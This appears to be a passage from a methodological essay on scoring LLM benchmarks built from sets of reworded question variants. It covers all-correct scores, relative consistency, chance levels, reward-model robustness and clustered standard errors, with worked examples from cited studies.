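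The original and the three variants for one dimension form a set. The study uses six combinations of models to answer the questions, write the variants and check them, which gives 23,170 observations. It counts agreement as high when the entropy score is at least 0.8.

| | Answer correct | Answer incorrect | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High agreement | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low agreement | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

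Agreement is clearly informative, since answers with low agreement were nearly six times as likely to be wrong as those with high agreement. But 1,213 of the 2,014 errors (60%) had high agreement. This is less surprising given that 90% of all answers had high agreement, so 90% of the errors would too if agreement had nothing to do with correctness. A developer who kept only the high-agreement answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors would remain and would be treated as reliable.

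Zhang and colleagues also argue that these errors are deep-seated, but their evidence for this is weaker. They report that the share of consistent errors barely changes as the threshold rises, falling from 7.2% of observations at 0.5 to 5.05% at 1. However, the table of agreement scores shows that four answers can't produce a score between 0.59 and 1. Any threshold in that range requires all four answers to agree, so the result for multiple-choice questions could hardly have changed.

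They also find that the model gave an identical wrong answer every time in 77.7% of the consistent errors. These 942 cases equal the number of consistent errors on multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice set can pass the 0.8 threshold only if its answers are identical, so the figure mainly reflects the mix of question types.

The sample is also smaller than the 23,170 observations suggest, because they reuse about 800 questions. The negation sets don't belong in the count either, because identical answers there are a failure to respond to the change. However, they supply only 42 of the 1,213 cases.

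Adding a second model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. On 4,264 cases that both models faced, both were wrong 282 times, whereas independent errors would have produced about 45. Part of the excess arises because some questions are hard for both models. Wrong gold answers could explain another part, since two models that were right every time would then both count as consistently wrong. This is less likely because the datasets come largely from professional exams, but it can't be ruled out.

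Comparing models by their self-agreement can be misleading too. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something and then check it. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. Since two answers can match by luck, they rescale the agreement rate *C* to (*C* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate expected by chance. On this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with standard errors of about 0.15.

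Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency across their tests with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. This is compatible with the finance results, which compare answers from the same models. A model's more consistent answers can be its better ones even if the most consistent model isn't the best. With only ten models, the ordering could change if different ones were selected.

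One remedy is to measure agreement only where the original answer was right, so that repeating an error earns no credit. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) call this measure "recall of performance" in *PertEval*. When they reversed the order of the options in questions from four subjects, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by only 2 points. The model kept just 62% of its right answers, but gains on other questions offset most of the losses. This measure needs gold answers, so it cannot replace them.

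### Prompts without a right answer

Some prompts have no gold answer. Suppose a model rates job applications from 1 to 10, and two applications differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests a man in one and a woman in the other. Nobody can say whether the right rating is 6 or 7, but both applications should get the same rating.

A single pair is weak evidence of bias, because the rating may change even when the same application is submitted twice. Over many pairs, the average signed difference shows whether the model favours one group, and the average unsigned difference shows how much the ratings change regardless of direction. A model that gives men an extra point in half the pairs and women an extra point in the other half is erratic but favours neither group. A self-agreement score would be the same for this model as for one that always gives men the extra point.

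Paired political prompts need a more specific relation between the answers. If one user requests an essay for a wealth tax and another requests one against it, the essays should take opposite sides but show equal effort. A grader can compare their length, their evidence and how often they undercut their own case. A model that refuses both requests or writes two equally poor essays would score as even-handed, so quality needs a separate score.

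Tests of refusals often pair a harmless request with a harmful one that looks similar. "How do I shoot a wedding at night?" is about photography, but a small change can make it a question about violence. The model should answer the first and refuse the second. A purely relational score would be a mistake here because it would give credit for any two different responses, even if the model refused the photographer and helped the attacker. The right behaviour is known for each request, so all-correct scoring works. It gives no credit to a model that refuses everything, just as it gives none to the always-yes model on opposite questions.

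### Reward models on reworded inputs

A *reward model* scores other models' responses, and developers use the scores to train those models. If the scores depend on wording, training can push a model towards high-scoring wording rather than better answers.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested this with pairs of responses from RewardBench, an existing benchmark that records which response in each pair is better. They altered the prompts and responses in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. They did not require the scores to stay the same, since a response in needless quotation marks arguably deserves a little less. They required the ranking to stay the same. If *y* is the better response to prompt *x*, *z* is the worse one and a prime marks the altered version, then

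score(*x*, *y*) > score(*x*, *z*) should hold exactly when score(*x′*, *y′*) > score(*x′*, *z′*)

Ten leading reward models, with 3 billion to about 70 billion parameters, all did worse on altered inputs, and some did worse than random choice. Models could use formatting as a shortcut on the mathematics pairs, because the better response always puts its final answer in a box and the worse response puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped these formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Seven of the models output a score directly, and the most accurate of these lost its lead after 18 of the 28 alterations.

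Wu and colleagues define robustness as an unchanged ranking, but they report drops in accuracy. A drop from 95% to 73% means the ranking flipped in at least 22% of pairs, and in more if some flips corrected a wrong ranking.

They also trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike. For a response *y* with a human score *s* and a paraphrase *y′*, the training minimises

(score(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + α(score(*x*, *y*) − score(*x*, *y′*))²

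The first term penalises distance from the human score and the second penalises disagreement between the two wordings. The weight α was 10. Without the first term, a model could reach a perfect result by giving every response the same score.

| Type of pair | Training | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Chat | With the agreement term | 90.5% | 82.6% |
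| Hard chat | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Hard chat | With the agreement term | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Code and mathematics | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% |
| Code and mathematics | With the agreement term | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The agreement term lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on the original inputs and raised them by 3 to 4 on the altered ones. Most of the alterations were not paraphrases, so the benefit extended to changes that the model had not trained on. The term also helped when the researchers used the reward model to choose the best of 64 responses or to train a model on such choices. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, preferred the results to those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of cases. It had also written the training paraphrases, so some of that preference may be due to the judge and the reward model favoring similar wording.

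## How set scores relate to ordinary accuracy

A low all-correct score can mean that a model gets few answers right, or that it gets most of them right but its errors are spread across many sets. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which all-correct scores are possible at the model's mean accuracy.

### The highest and lowest possible scores

Suppose every set has *k* versions and the model's mean accuracy is *p*. The all-correct score can't exceed *p*, because a perfect set adds the same amount to both scores, while any other set adds nothing to the all-correct score and may still add to the mean. The lower limit comes from counting errors. With *N* sets there are *Nk*(1 − *p*) wrong answers. One wrong answer is enough to fail a set, so they can fail at most that many sets, which is a share of *k*(1 − *p*). This gives

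max(0, 1 − *k*(1 − *p*)) ≤ all-correct score ≤ *p*

Where the score falls between these limits depends on whether the errors fall in the same sets. It is at the upper limit if the model gets every set either entirely right or entirely wrong, and at the lower limit if no set contains more than one error.

*IBBench-Light* (2026) includes a real example of the lower limit. In each of its 144 pairs, one version calls for executing an outside instruction and the other calls for processing it.

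| Model | Both right | Only execution right | Only processing right | Neither right | Mean accuracy | Possible all-correct scores | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 97 | 35 | 12 | 0 | 83.7% | 67.4% to 83.7% | 67.4% |
| Mistral | 60 | 42 | 32 | 10 | 67.4% | 34.7% to 67.4% | 41.7% |

Qwen never got both halves of a pair wrong, so its set score is the lowest possible for its accuracy. It still got both halves right in far more pairs than Mistral did.

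Separate accuracies for the two versions don't determine how many pairs have both answers right, as the two imaginary models in the opening example show. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves this. Accuracy can also change while the set score stays the same. When an audit of *IBBench-Light* rejected eight answers from a third model, SmolLM2, for missing capitals, its successes on the execution version fell from 28 to 20. Its number of complete pairs stayed at nine because it had already failed the other version in each affected pair.

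### Why larger sets give lower scores

If a right answer to one version tells us nothing about the model's chances on the others, the answers are independent and the expected all-correct score is *pᵏ*. At 90% accuracy, the possibilities are:

| Versions per set | Lowest possible score | Independent answers | Errors always in the same sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
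| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |

For pairs, the score predicted by independence is only (1 − *p*)² above the lowest possible score, or 1 percentage point at 90% accuracy, so beating it means little for an accurate model. Most models should beat it on paraphrases, because a hard question tends to stay hard when reworded. In the ten-set example, independence predicts an all-correct score of 28%, and the model scored 50%.

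Adding a version to a set can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) shows a similar effect for self-agreement. As the number of paraphrases per question rose from none to five, the share of questions on which models gave the same answer to every wording fell steadily.

When a variant changes the correct answer, a model that repeats its answer must get at least one version wrong, so its set score can fall below what would be expected if its errors were independent. *TwinPast* (2026) tests models that answer questions about a video as it plays, using pairs of videos for which the right answers differ. Nine of the systems it tested gave different answers on more than 2% of pairs. These nine gave the same answer to both videos in 82% to 89% of the pairs they failed.

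### What guessing earns

A random guesser gets a four-option question right 25% of the time, two such questions 6.25% of the time and five about 0.1% of the time. When a benchmark mixes formats, the chance level has to be worked out for each set and then averaged. *TwinPast* has 217 pairs with two options, 127 with four and 6 with six, so guessing solves

(217 × 1/4 + 127 × 1/16 + 6 × 1/36) / 350 = 17.82%

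of them. Squaring the guesser's accuracy on single questions, which is 40.4%, would give only 16.3%. One of the systems, Dispider, solved 68 of the 350 pairs. That is 19.4%, which might pass for modest ability if the chance level were missing. Another, VideoLLM-online, gave the same answer on 344 pairs and so could solve at most six, when guessing would solve about 62.

The chance level for a set can differ from the product of the chance levels for its parts. Winoground presents two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and the model scores how well each caption fits each image. As *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) explains, the model must choose the right caption for both images, which has a chance level of 1/4, and the right image for both captions, also 1/4. The chance level for passing both tests is 1/6 rather than 1/16, because both use the same four scores.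 The model passes both when its scores for the two correct pairings are higher than its scores for the two incorrect ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders of the scores.

Changing the rule for passing a group also changes the chance of passing by guessing. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) passes a group if the two correct pairings have a higher total score than the two incorrect ones. Under this rule, the score for SigLIP-B16, an image–text model, rises from 10.25% to 67%, and GPT-4.1's from 69.75% to 91.38%. But guessing now succeeds half the time, so much of SigLIP's gain comes from an easier test. The paper argues that the old rule undercounts ability, since a model can use the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image to find the right matching without passing every separate comparison. That is a fair point about the model, but the new rule makes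 the paper's comparison with people less secure, because the human estimate of 85.5% comes from the old rule.

### Comparing benchmarks

A model with 90% accuracy and independent answers would be expected to get every answer right on 81% of pairs and 59% of sets of five. Set scores from benchmarks with different set sizes *k* therefore can't be compared directly. Taking the *k*th root of each score would recover the accuracy only if the answers were independent.

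Raw all-correct scores can be misleading, as two of the 2020 contrast sets show. RoBERTa scored 78.8% on PERSPECTRUM and 59.0% on BoolQ. PERSPECTRUM has two versions per set, so the model's mean accuracy of 88.0% would give an all-correct score of 77.4% if its right answers were independent of one another. BoolQ averages almost six versions per set, and the model's mean accuracy of about 74% would give roughly 17% on the same assumption. The model's right answers were therefore much more concentrated in the same sets on BoolQ, even though its all-correct score was lower there.

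If a benchmark's publishers release the mark for every version, a researcher can rescore large sets as smaller ones, such as pairs. For instance, if a model answers four of the five versions in a set correctly, both answers are right in six of the ten possible pairs, so the set's pair score is 60%. This allows benchmarks to be compared at the same set size, but they may still differ in their edits and in the number of answer options.

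### Relative consistency

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose a way to judge an all-correct score against the accuracy behind it. They keep the model's number of right answers fixed and imagine scattering them at random over all the versions. *Relative consistency* is the probability that such a random arrangement gives an all-correct score no higher than the model's. (Their abstract words it the other way round, as the chance that an equally accurate model would do better, but their formula and results follow the definition given here.)

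For *n* pairs, let *a* be the number of right answers and *c* the number of complete pairs, meaning pairs with both answers right. Write C(*n*, *r*) for the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. There are C(2*n*, *a*) ways to place the right answers. The number of these with exactly *c* complete pairs is

*m*(*c*, *a*) = C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2ᵃ⁻²ᶜ

The first factor counts the ways to choose the complete pairs, which account for 2*c* of the right answers. The second counts the ways to distribute the remaining *a* − 2*c* right answers among the other pairs, with at most one in each so that no other pair is complete. The third counts the ways to place each of these on either the original or the variant. Relative consistency is the sum of *m* over every possible number of complete pairs up to the model's own, divided by C(2*n*, *a*).

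With three pairs and four right answers, there are C(6, 4) = 15 possible arrangements. Of these, 3 × 1 × 4 = 12 have one complete pair and 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 have two. A model with two complete pairs has a relative consistency of 100%. A model with one has 80%, because ties count in its favour, so in a very small test even a model with the fewest possible complete pairs can have a high relative consistency.

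Johnson and Marasović give a larger example with 100 pairs:

| Right answers out of 200 | Complete pairs | Possible range | Average over random arrangements | Relative consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | 45 | 30 to 65 | 42.1 | 93.0% |
| 150 | 55 | 50 to 75 | 56.2 | 37.1% |

Someone choosing a model for practical use would prefer the more accurate one. But someone comparing training methods would also want to know that the less accurate model has the stronger tendency to get whole pairs right.

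The contrast between 93.0% and 37.1% comes from only a few answers. One model completed about three more pairs than the random average, and the other about one fewer. The number of completed pairs varies little across random arrangements, with a standard deviation of about two, so small differences change the measure a lot. If the more accurate model had completed 57 pairs instead of 55 with the same number of right answers, its relative consistency would have been about 76%.

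### Two similar scores with opposite readings

Johnson and Marasović applied the measure to four of the 2020 contrast sets. The table also shows the all-correct score that random arrangements would give on average.

| Test | Pairs | Mean accuracy | Random average | Actual all-correct score | Relative consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency parsing | 150 | 55.3% | 30.5% | 17.3% | about 0% |
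| ROPES | 974 | 40.1% | 16.1% | 17.6% | 97.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | 88.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 97.6% |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 26.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 95.2% |

The parser and the ROPES model have almost the same all-correct score but opposite relative consistencies. The parser's low relative consistency is convincing because its all-correct score was 13 points below the random average. This fits the earlier finding that the parser attached phrases by a fixed preference and rarely changed its choice.

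The high relative consistency values are less impressive than they look, because all three models beat the random average by only 1 or 2 points. Relative consistency measures how unlikely a score would be under random placement, not how far it is above the average, so even a small excess produces a high value when there are enough pairs. Johnson and Marasović suggest that the MC-TACO model had at least generalised well in the few cases it handled, but an excess of 1.3 points seems weak evidence for that.

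In large tests, relative consistency can stop distinguishing between models. Dua and colleagues trained T5 with three methods and tested each model on 844 pairs from ROPES. The all-correct scores were 52.1%, 55.6% and 64.7%, but relative consistency was 100.0% each time. Johnson and Marasović credit the two newer methods with raising accuracy without lowering relative consistency. However, the three scores exceed the random averages by about 9, 9 and 6 points, so the method with the highest score had the smallest margin. Relative consistency did not reflect this difference because it was at its maximum for all three.

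### Testing the assumptions

The random arrangement treats every question as equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is unrealistic. Suppose half of 100 pairs are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer to each version, and half are hard, with a 35% chance. Mean accuracy is 65%. Even if the two answers in each pair are otherwise independent, about 51 pairs will have both answers right, compared with 42 for the average random arrangement. Relative consistency would be close to 100%. Most real models are also more accurate on some questions than on others, so the "equally accurate model" in the comparison is easier to beat than most real models.

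Results on CondaQA, a dataset about negation, suggest that this matters. Each original comes with a paraphrase, a variant that changes what is negated and a variant without the negation. The larger of the two UnifiedQA-v2 models tested has 3 billion parameters. The smaller one, under standard training, got these results:

| Versions scored together | Accuracy | All-correct score | Relative consistency |
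| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original and paraphrase | 66.3% | 58.2% | 100.0% |
| Original and changed scope | 66.8% | 42.9% | 17.1% |
| Original and no negation | 67.1% | 42.4% | 10.1% |
| All four | 67.2% | 27.0% | 99.9% |

Paraphrase pairs had a relative consistency of 100.0% for both models under every training method. A paraphrase usually has the same difficulty and gold answer as its original, so a model that gets one right tends to get the other right. A model that always answers yes would also reach about 100% on paraphrases if half the gold answers were yes, and about 0% on pairs with opposite answers. The measure is suitable for comparing models on the same pairs, but not for comparing paraphrases with answer-changing variants.

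A small change in accuracy can also shift relative consistency substantially. With one of the other training methods, the smaller model's accuracy on the changed-scope pairs dropped from 66.8% to 66.3%, apparently two answers out of 392, while its number of complete pairs stayed the same. Its relative consistency rose from 17.1% to 30.4%. Johnson and Marasović think the model may have unlearned a few single answers without losing any complete pair. That may be so, but two lost answers are weak evidence that the model's behavior changed.

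The last row of the table shows a problem with larger sets. Johnson and Marasović extend their formula to any set size by counting all arrangements and correcting for those that would complete additional sets. But they advise against using it beyond pairs in most cases, because strong consistency between two versions can raise the value for the whole set. This apparently happened on CondaQA, where the value for all four versions is 99.9% even though the values for two of the three edits are low.

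To reinterpret the 2020 results, Johnson and Marasović averaged the published accuracies on the original test and on the variants, assuming that accuracy on the full test matched accuracy on the originals chosen for the contrast set. The parser didn't require this assumption, because Gardner and colleagues report its 64.7% accuracy on the chosen originals themselves. The assumption may matter for ROPES. The grading also differs, because accuracy counts only exact matches with the gold answer, while the all-correct score accepts any answer with an F1 above 0.8.

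The ROPES result leaves no margin for such errors. If the model's mean accuracy on the selected pairs, graded by the same rule as the sets, were 42% instead of 40.1%, the random average would be 17.6%, equal to the model's set score, and the model's relative consistency would fall from 97.8% to about 50%. No plausible correction of this size would overturn the parser's result.

### Other ways to allow for accuracy

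Johnson and Marasović also consider two simpler measures. The first places the number of complete pairs on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible for the model's accuracy. In their 100-pair example, this gives 43% for the less accurate model and 20% for the more accurate one. The second is the share of complete pairs among those with at least one right answer. This gives 53% and 58%, which reverses the order of the two models. Johnson and Marasović prefer relative consistency because it can be interpreted as a probability.

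*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the similar name "relative consistency score" for something else. It pairs an easy question with a harder one that includes all its steps, and measures how often a model that solves the hard question also solves the easy one. The score is where this rate falls between two reference points. The lower is the model's accuracy on easy questions, which is the rate expected if solving the hard question made no difference to the chance of solving the easy one. The upper comes from a rule of thumb, because the strict mathematical limits were too loose to be useful. On code, GPT-4 Turbo solved the easy question 88.1% of the time when it solved the hard one, giving a relative score of 34.8%. Llama2-70B-Chat did so 74.7% of the time, giving a relative score of 81.5%. GPT-4 Turbo's reference points are only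 about 7 points apart, so a small change in its rate would move its relative score considerably.

Another approach starts from how much results vary within each task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run an agent several times on the same task and compute (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the share of successful runs. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They describe this as separating consistency from capability, and call it one of several possible strategies for doing so. But accuracy still affects the score, which for pairs of independent answers would average 0.82 at 90% accuracy and 0.50 at 50%.

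Cavalin and colleagues instead combine the two quantities in consistency-rebalanced accuracy, which uses the all-correct score to scale down the accuracy of inconsistent models. The combined score may be convenient for a leaderboard, but readers can't tell from it whether a low result comes from too few right answers or from right answers scattered over many sets.

The most useful complement to relative consistency may be Cohen's kappa, an old measure of agreement that corrects for chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses it to test whether vision models and people fail on the same images. It can equally compare the marks for two versions of a question:

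κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here agreement means that both answers are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is calculated from the two accuracies, assuming independence. Kappa is 0 if the answers are independent, 1 if the marks always match, and negative if right answers are spread over more pairs than independence predicts. The published figures give −0.49 for the parser and 0.09 for ROPES. The parser's errors were strongly spread out, while the ROPES model's answers were close to independent, a difference that 0% and 97.8% do not make clear.

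Kappa also uses the separate accuracies on originals and variants, whereas relative consistency pools them. On MC-TACO, where accuracy was 38.0% on originals and 14.0% on variants, 5.3% of pairs would be complete if the answers were independent, compared with 6.7% using the pooled accuracy, so the model did somewhat better than its relative consistency suggests. But kappa is still affected by difficulty, because mixing easy and hard questions in the same test pushes it above 0. Comparing several models on the same sets deals with this better, since they all face the same mix.

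## Averaging over sets and stating the uncertainty

A benchmark score is an average over sets, and the method of averaging can change which of two models scores higher. The score also depends on which questions happened to be in the benchmark. An error bar should show how much the score could vary with the choice of questions, but the usual formula makes the bar too short when questions come in sets.

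### Weighting

If every set has the same number of versions, averaging the set scores gives the same mean accuracy as pooling all the answers. The two methods can differ when set sizes vary, for instance because a filter rejected some paraphrases. If question A has seven variants while B and C have one each, pooling gives A more weight than B and C combined, whereas averaging the set scores weights all three questions equally.

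| | A (8 versions) | B (2 versions) | C (2 versions) | All answers pooled | Average of set scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 8 right | 1 right | 0 right | 75% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 4 right | 2 right | 2 right | 67% | 83% |

Pooling the twelve answers puts Model 1 ahead because eight of them come from A, but averaging the set scores puts Model 2 ahead because each question then counts for a third of the final score.

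A question often has more variants just because it was easier to reword, which is no reason to count it more, so averaging the set scores is the better default. Pooling makes sense when group sizes reflect something the evaluator cares about. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects of very different sizes. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that scores on samples with the same number of tasks from each chosen project, which describe a typical project, were 3 to 4 points below the average over all 500 tasks, which describes a typical task.

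Weighting also matters within a set. If a set has five variants with typing errors and one paraphrase, its mean mostly reflects performance on typing errors. An evaluator can avoid this by averaging within each kind of change first, then across kinds. Equal weights do not remove the effect of set size on the all-correct score, because larger sets are harder to pass. To address this, an evaluator can draw the same number of versions from every set or report results for each set size separately.

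### Matching the baseline

Often only some originals have variants. GSM-Symbolic turns 100 school word problems from GSM8K into templates with changeable names and numbers, at three levels of difficulty. Only 50 of the 100 originals have a template at the level called P2. Measuring how much harder P2 is requires comparing a model's accuracy on P2 with its accuracy on those 50 originals.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of the originals that have variants, 70% of the other originals, and 82% of the variants. Accuracy is 8 points lower on the variants than on the originals they came from. Comparing the variants with all the originals, where accuracy is 80%, would make the variants look slightly easier.

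The originals chosen for editing are rarely a random sample. In the 2020 contrast sets, the dependency parser scored 33 points lower on the variants than on prepositions in ordinary text, but 14 of those points separate ordinary text from the originals chosen for editing. Only the remaining 19 points, the drop from the originals to their variants, can be due to the edits.

Unreadable answers can also cause accuracy and agreement to be calculated on different pairs. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* counts unreadable answers as wrong when it reports accuracy, but drops a pair from its agreement figures if either answer is unreadable. When it plots mean accuracy beside those figures, it recalculates the mean on the remaining pairs.

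### Why 40 answers count as 15

A *standard error* estimates how far a score would typically move if the benchmark contained other questions of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly treats the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population. For *n* independent answers and accuracy *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The ten-set example has 29 right answers out of 40, so the formula gives √(0.725 × 0.275/40), or 7.1 percentage points.

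Those 40 answers are not independent, though. The model got all four versions of one question wrong, probably for a single reason, and the formula counts this as four pieces of evidence. A *clustered standard error* treats each set as one draw. If *m*ᵢ is the mean accuracy on set *i*, *m̄* is the average over sets and *N* is the number of sets, then

SE = √( Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)² / (*N*(*N* − 1)) )

In the example, the squared differences add up to 1.18, so the standard error is √(1.18/90), or 11.5 points. Miller's formula, which also works for pooled sets of unequal size, multiplies the deviations of each pair of answers in the same set and adds up the products. When the sets are equal in size, the only difference from the formula above is that it divides by *N*² instead of *N*(*N* − 1), which gives 10.9 points here. The difference is negligible with hundreds of sets.

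The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, the square of the standard error. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For sets of *k* versions it is

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between two answers in the same set. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) includes a short derivation, for answers that all have the same chance *p* of being right. The number of right answers in a set is a sum of *k* marks. Each mark has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs of marks adds a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*). The total is *kp*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*], and without correlation the bracket would be 1.

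In the ten-set example the design effect is about 2.6, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.54. Dividing 40 by 2.6 gives 15, so the 40 answers carry about as much information as 15 independent ones.

Miller reports the same comparison for Anthropic models on real benchmarks. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, so the translations of a question form a set of meaning-preserving variants. The naive standard error was 0.86 points and the clustered one was 1.62. That is a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 answers are worth roughly 700 independent ones. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. If several original inputs concern one passage, as in DROP, their sets are related to each other, so the passage is the unit to cluster on.

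The all-correct score does not need this adjustment when the sets are independent, because each set contributes a single mark. But its standard error is larger. With five passes in ten sets, the same formula gives 16.7 points, compared with 11.5 for the mean.

### More originals or more variants

With a fixed number of model calls, every extra variant means fewer originals. For 40 answers at the accuracy and correlation of the ten-set example, the formula gives:

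| Originals | Versions of each | Standard error of mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1 | 7.1 points |
| 20 | 2 | 8.8 points |
| 10 | 4 | 11.5 points |
| 4 | 10 | 17.1 points |

Suppose the evaluator can collect 40 more answers. Writing four more variants for each of the ten originals lowers the standard error from 11.5 to 10.9 points, while adding ten new sets lowers it to 8.1. However many versions a set has, it provides no more information than 1/*ρ* independent answers, which is fewer than two at a correlation of 0.54.

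Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model. Each test had 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty, but the designs differed in how many templates the problems came from. Qiu drew 1,000 tests for each design and measured how much the scores varied and how often a 95% interval contained the score on the full pool.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Naive intervals that contained the full-pool score | Intervals from resampling whole templates |
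| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The naive intervals had nearly the same width in every row, so a reader could not tell from the output of the last design that its interval misses the true value half the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

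The textbook formula predicted that scores from the 10 × 10 design would vary 2.77 times as much as scores from the 100 × 1 design, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The formula assumes an endless supply of templates. The 100 × 1 tests used a large share of the available templates, which reduced the variation in their scores, and a version of the formula that accounts for this predicted a ratio of 3.49. An evaluator who only wants the score on a fixed pool of templates can use the narrower error bar from this version, but a claim about word problems in general needs the wider one from the textbook formula.

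Correlations can also be far lower. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a median correlation of about 0.03 between tasks from the same software project. Replacing 40 random tasks with 20 from each of two projects raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Paraphrases of one question have much more in common than two bugs in the same program do.

A test still needs more than one version of each original to measure consistency. The number of variants should depend on what the set score is meant to show, and the rest of the budget should go to originals.

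### Comparing two models on the same sets

Suppose a second model takes the ten-set test.

| Set | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 100% each | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 72.5% |
| Second model | 100% each | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Difference | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 10 |

The clustered standard errors of the two averages are 11.5 and 12.5 points. If the models had answered unrelated questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(11.5² + 12.5²), or 17 points, and a lead of 10 would mean nothing. But the same sets were hard for both models, and subtracting one score from the other within each set removes that shared difficulty. Applying the clustered formula to the bottom row gives 4.1 points. In general,

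SE²(difference) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2*r* × SE(A) × SE(B)

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' set scores. It is 0.95 in this invented case, which is very high. At 0.5, the standard error would be 12 points. Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever two models answer the same questions, since the extra precision costs nothing.

A design effect calculated for one model's accuracy is easy to misapply to the difference between models. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with roughly 5,000 questions, built from rules that yield about 45 questions each. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule averaged 0.90, so the questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and at 75% accuracy the interval widened from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. The paper concludes that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, which scored within a point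 of each other, can't be separated. They may well be equally good, but the wide interval doesn't show this, because it includes variation from the choice of rules, and all three models were tested on the same rules.

*Who Gets Named* (2026) handles this correctly. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each, and a design effect of 5.9 reduced the 2,400 answers to an effective 407 for estimating an overall rate. The paper does not use that correction to compare the models, because they all answered the same prompts and the correction would go in the wrong direction. For a comparison, the relevant correlation is between *differences* in the same set, and *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) calculates its design effect from those differences.

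Subtracting within sets also works for comparing a model's scores on originals and variants. The first model got 80% of its originals and 70% of its variants right. The standard error of this 10-point fall is 17.7 points if the originals and variants are treated as separate tests, but 8.7 points if the difference is taken within each set. Even with the smaller standard error, the fall could still be due to chance.

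Miller also calculates that a comparison needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, under plausible assumptions about how the models' scores vary. For a set-based test, this figure is closer to the number of sets needed than to the number of answers.

### When there are few sets

Ten sets are too few for the usual approximation, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve. The first model's lead of 10 points is more than twice its standard error of 4.1, which would normally count as significant, but the whole lead comes from four sets. If each of those were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same model one time in eight.

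Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulating tests with known true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. In small tests with grouped questions, both the plain and the clustered intervals contained it too rarely. The formula fails most visibly when a model passes every set, because it then gives a standard error of zero.

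For an all-correct score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an old formula for proportions that common statistics software includes. It runs from 24% to 76% when five of ten sets pass, and from 72% to 100% when all ten pass.

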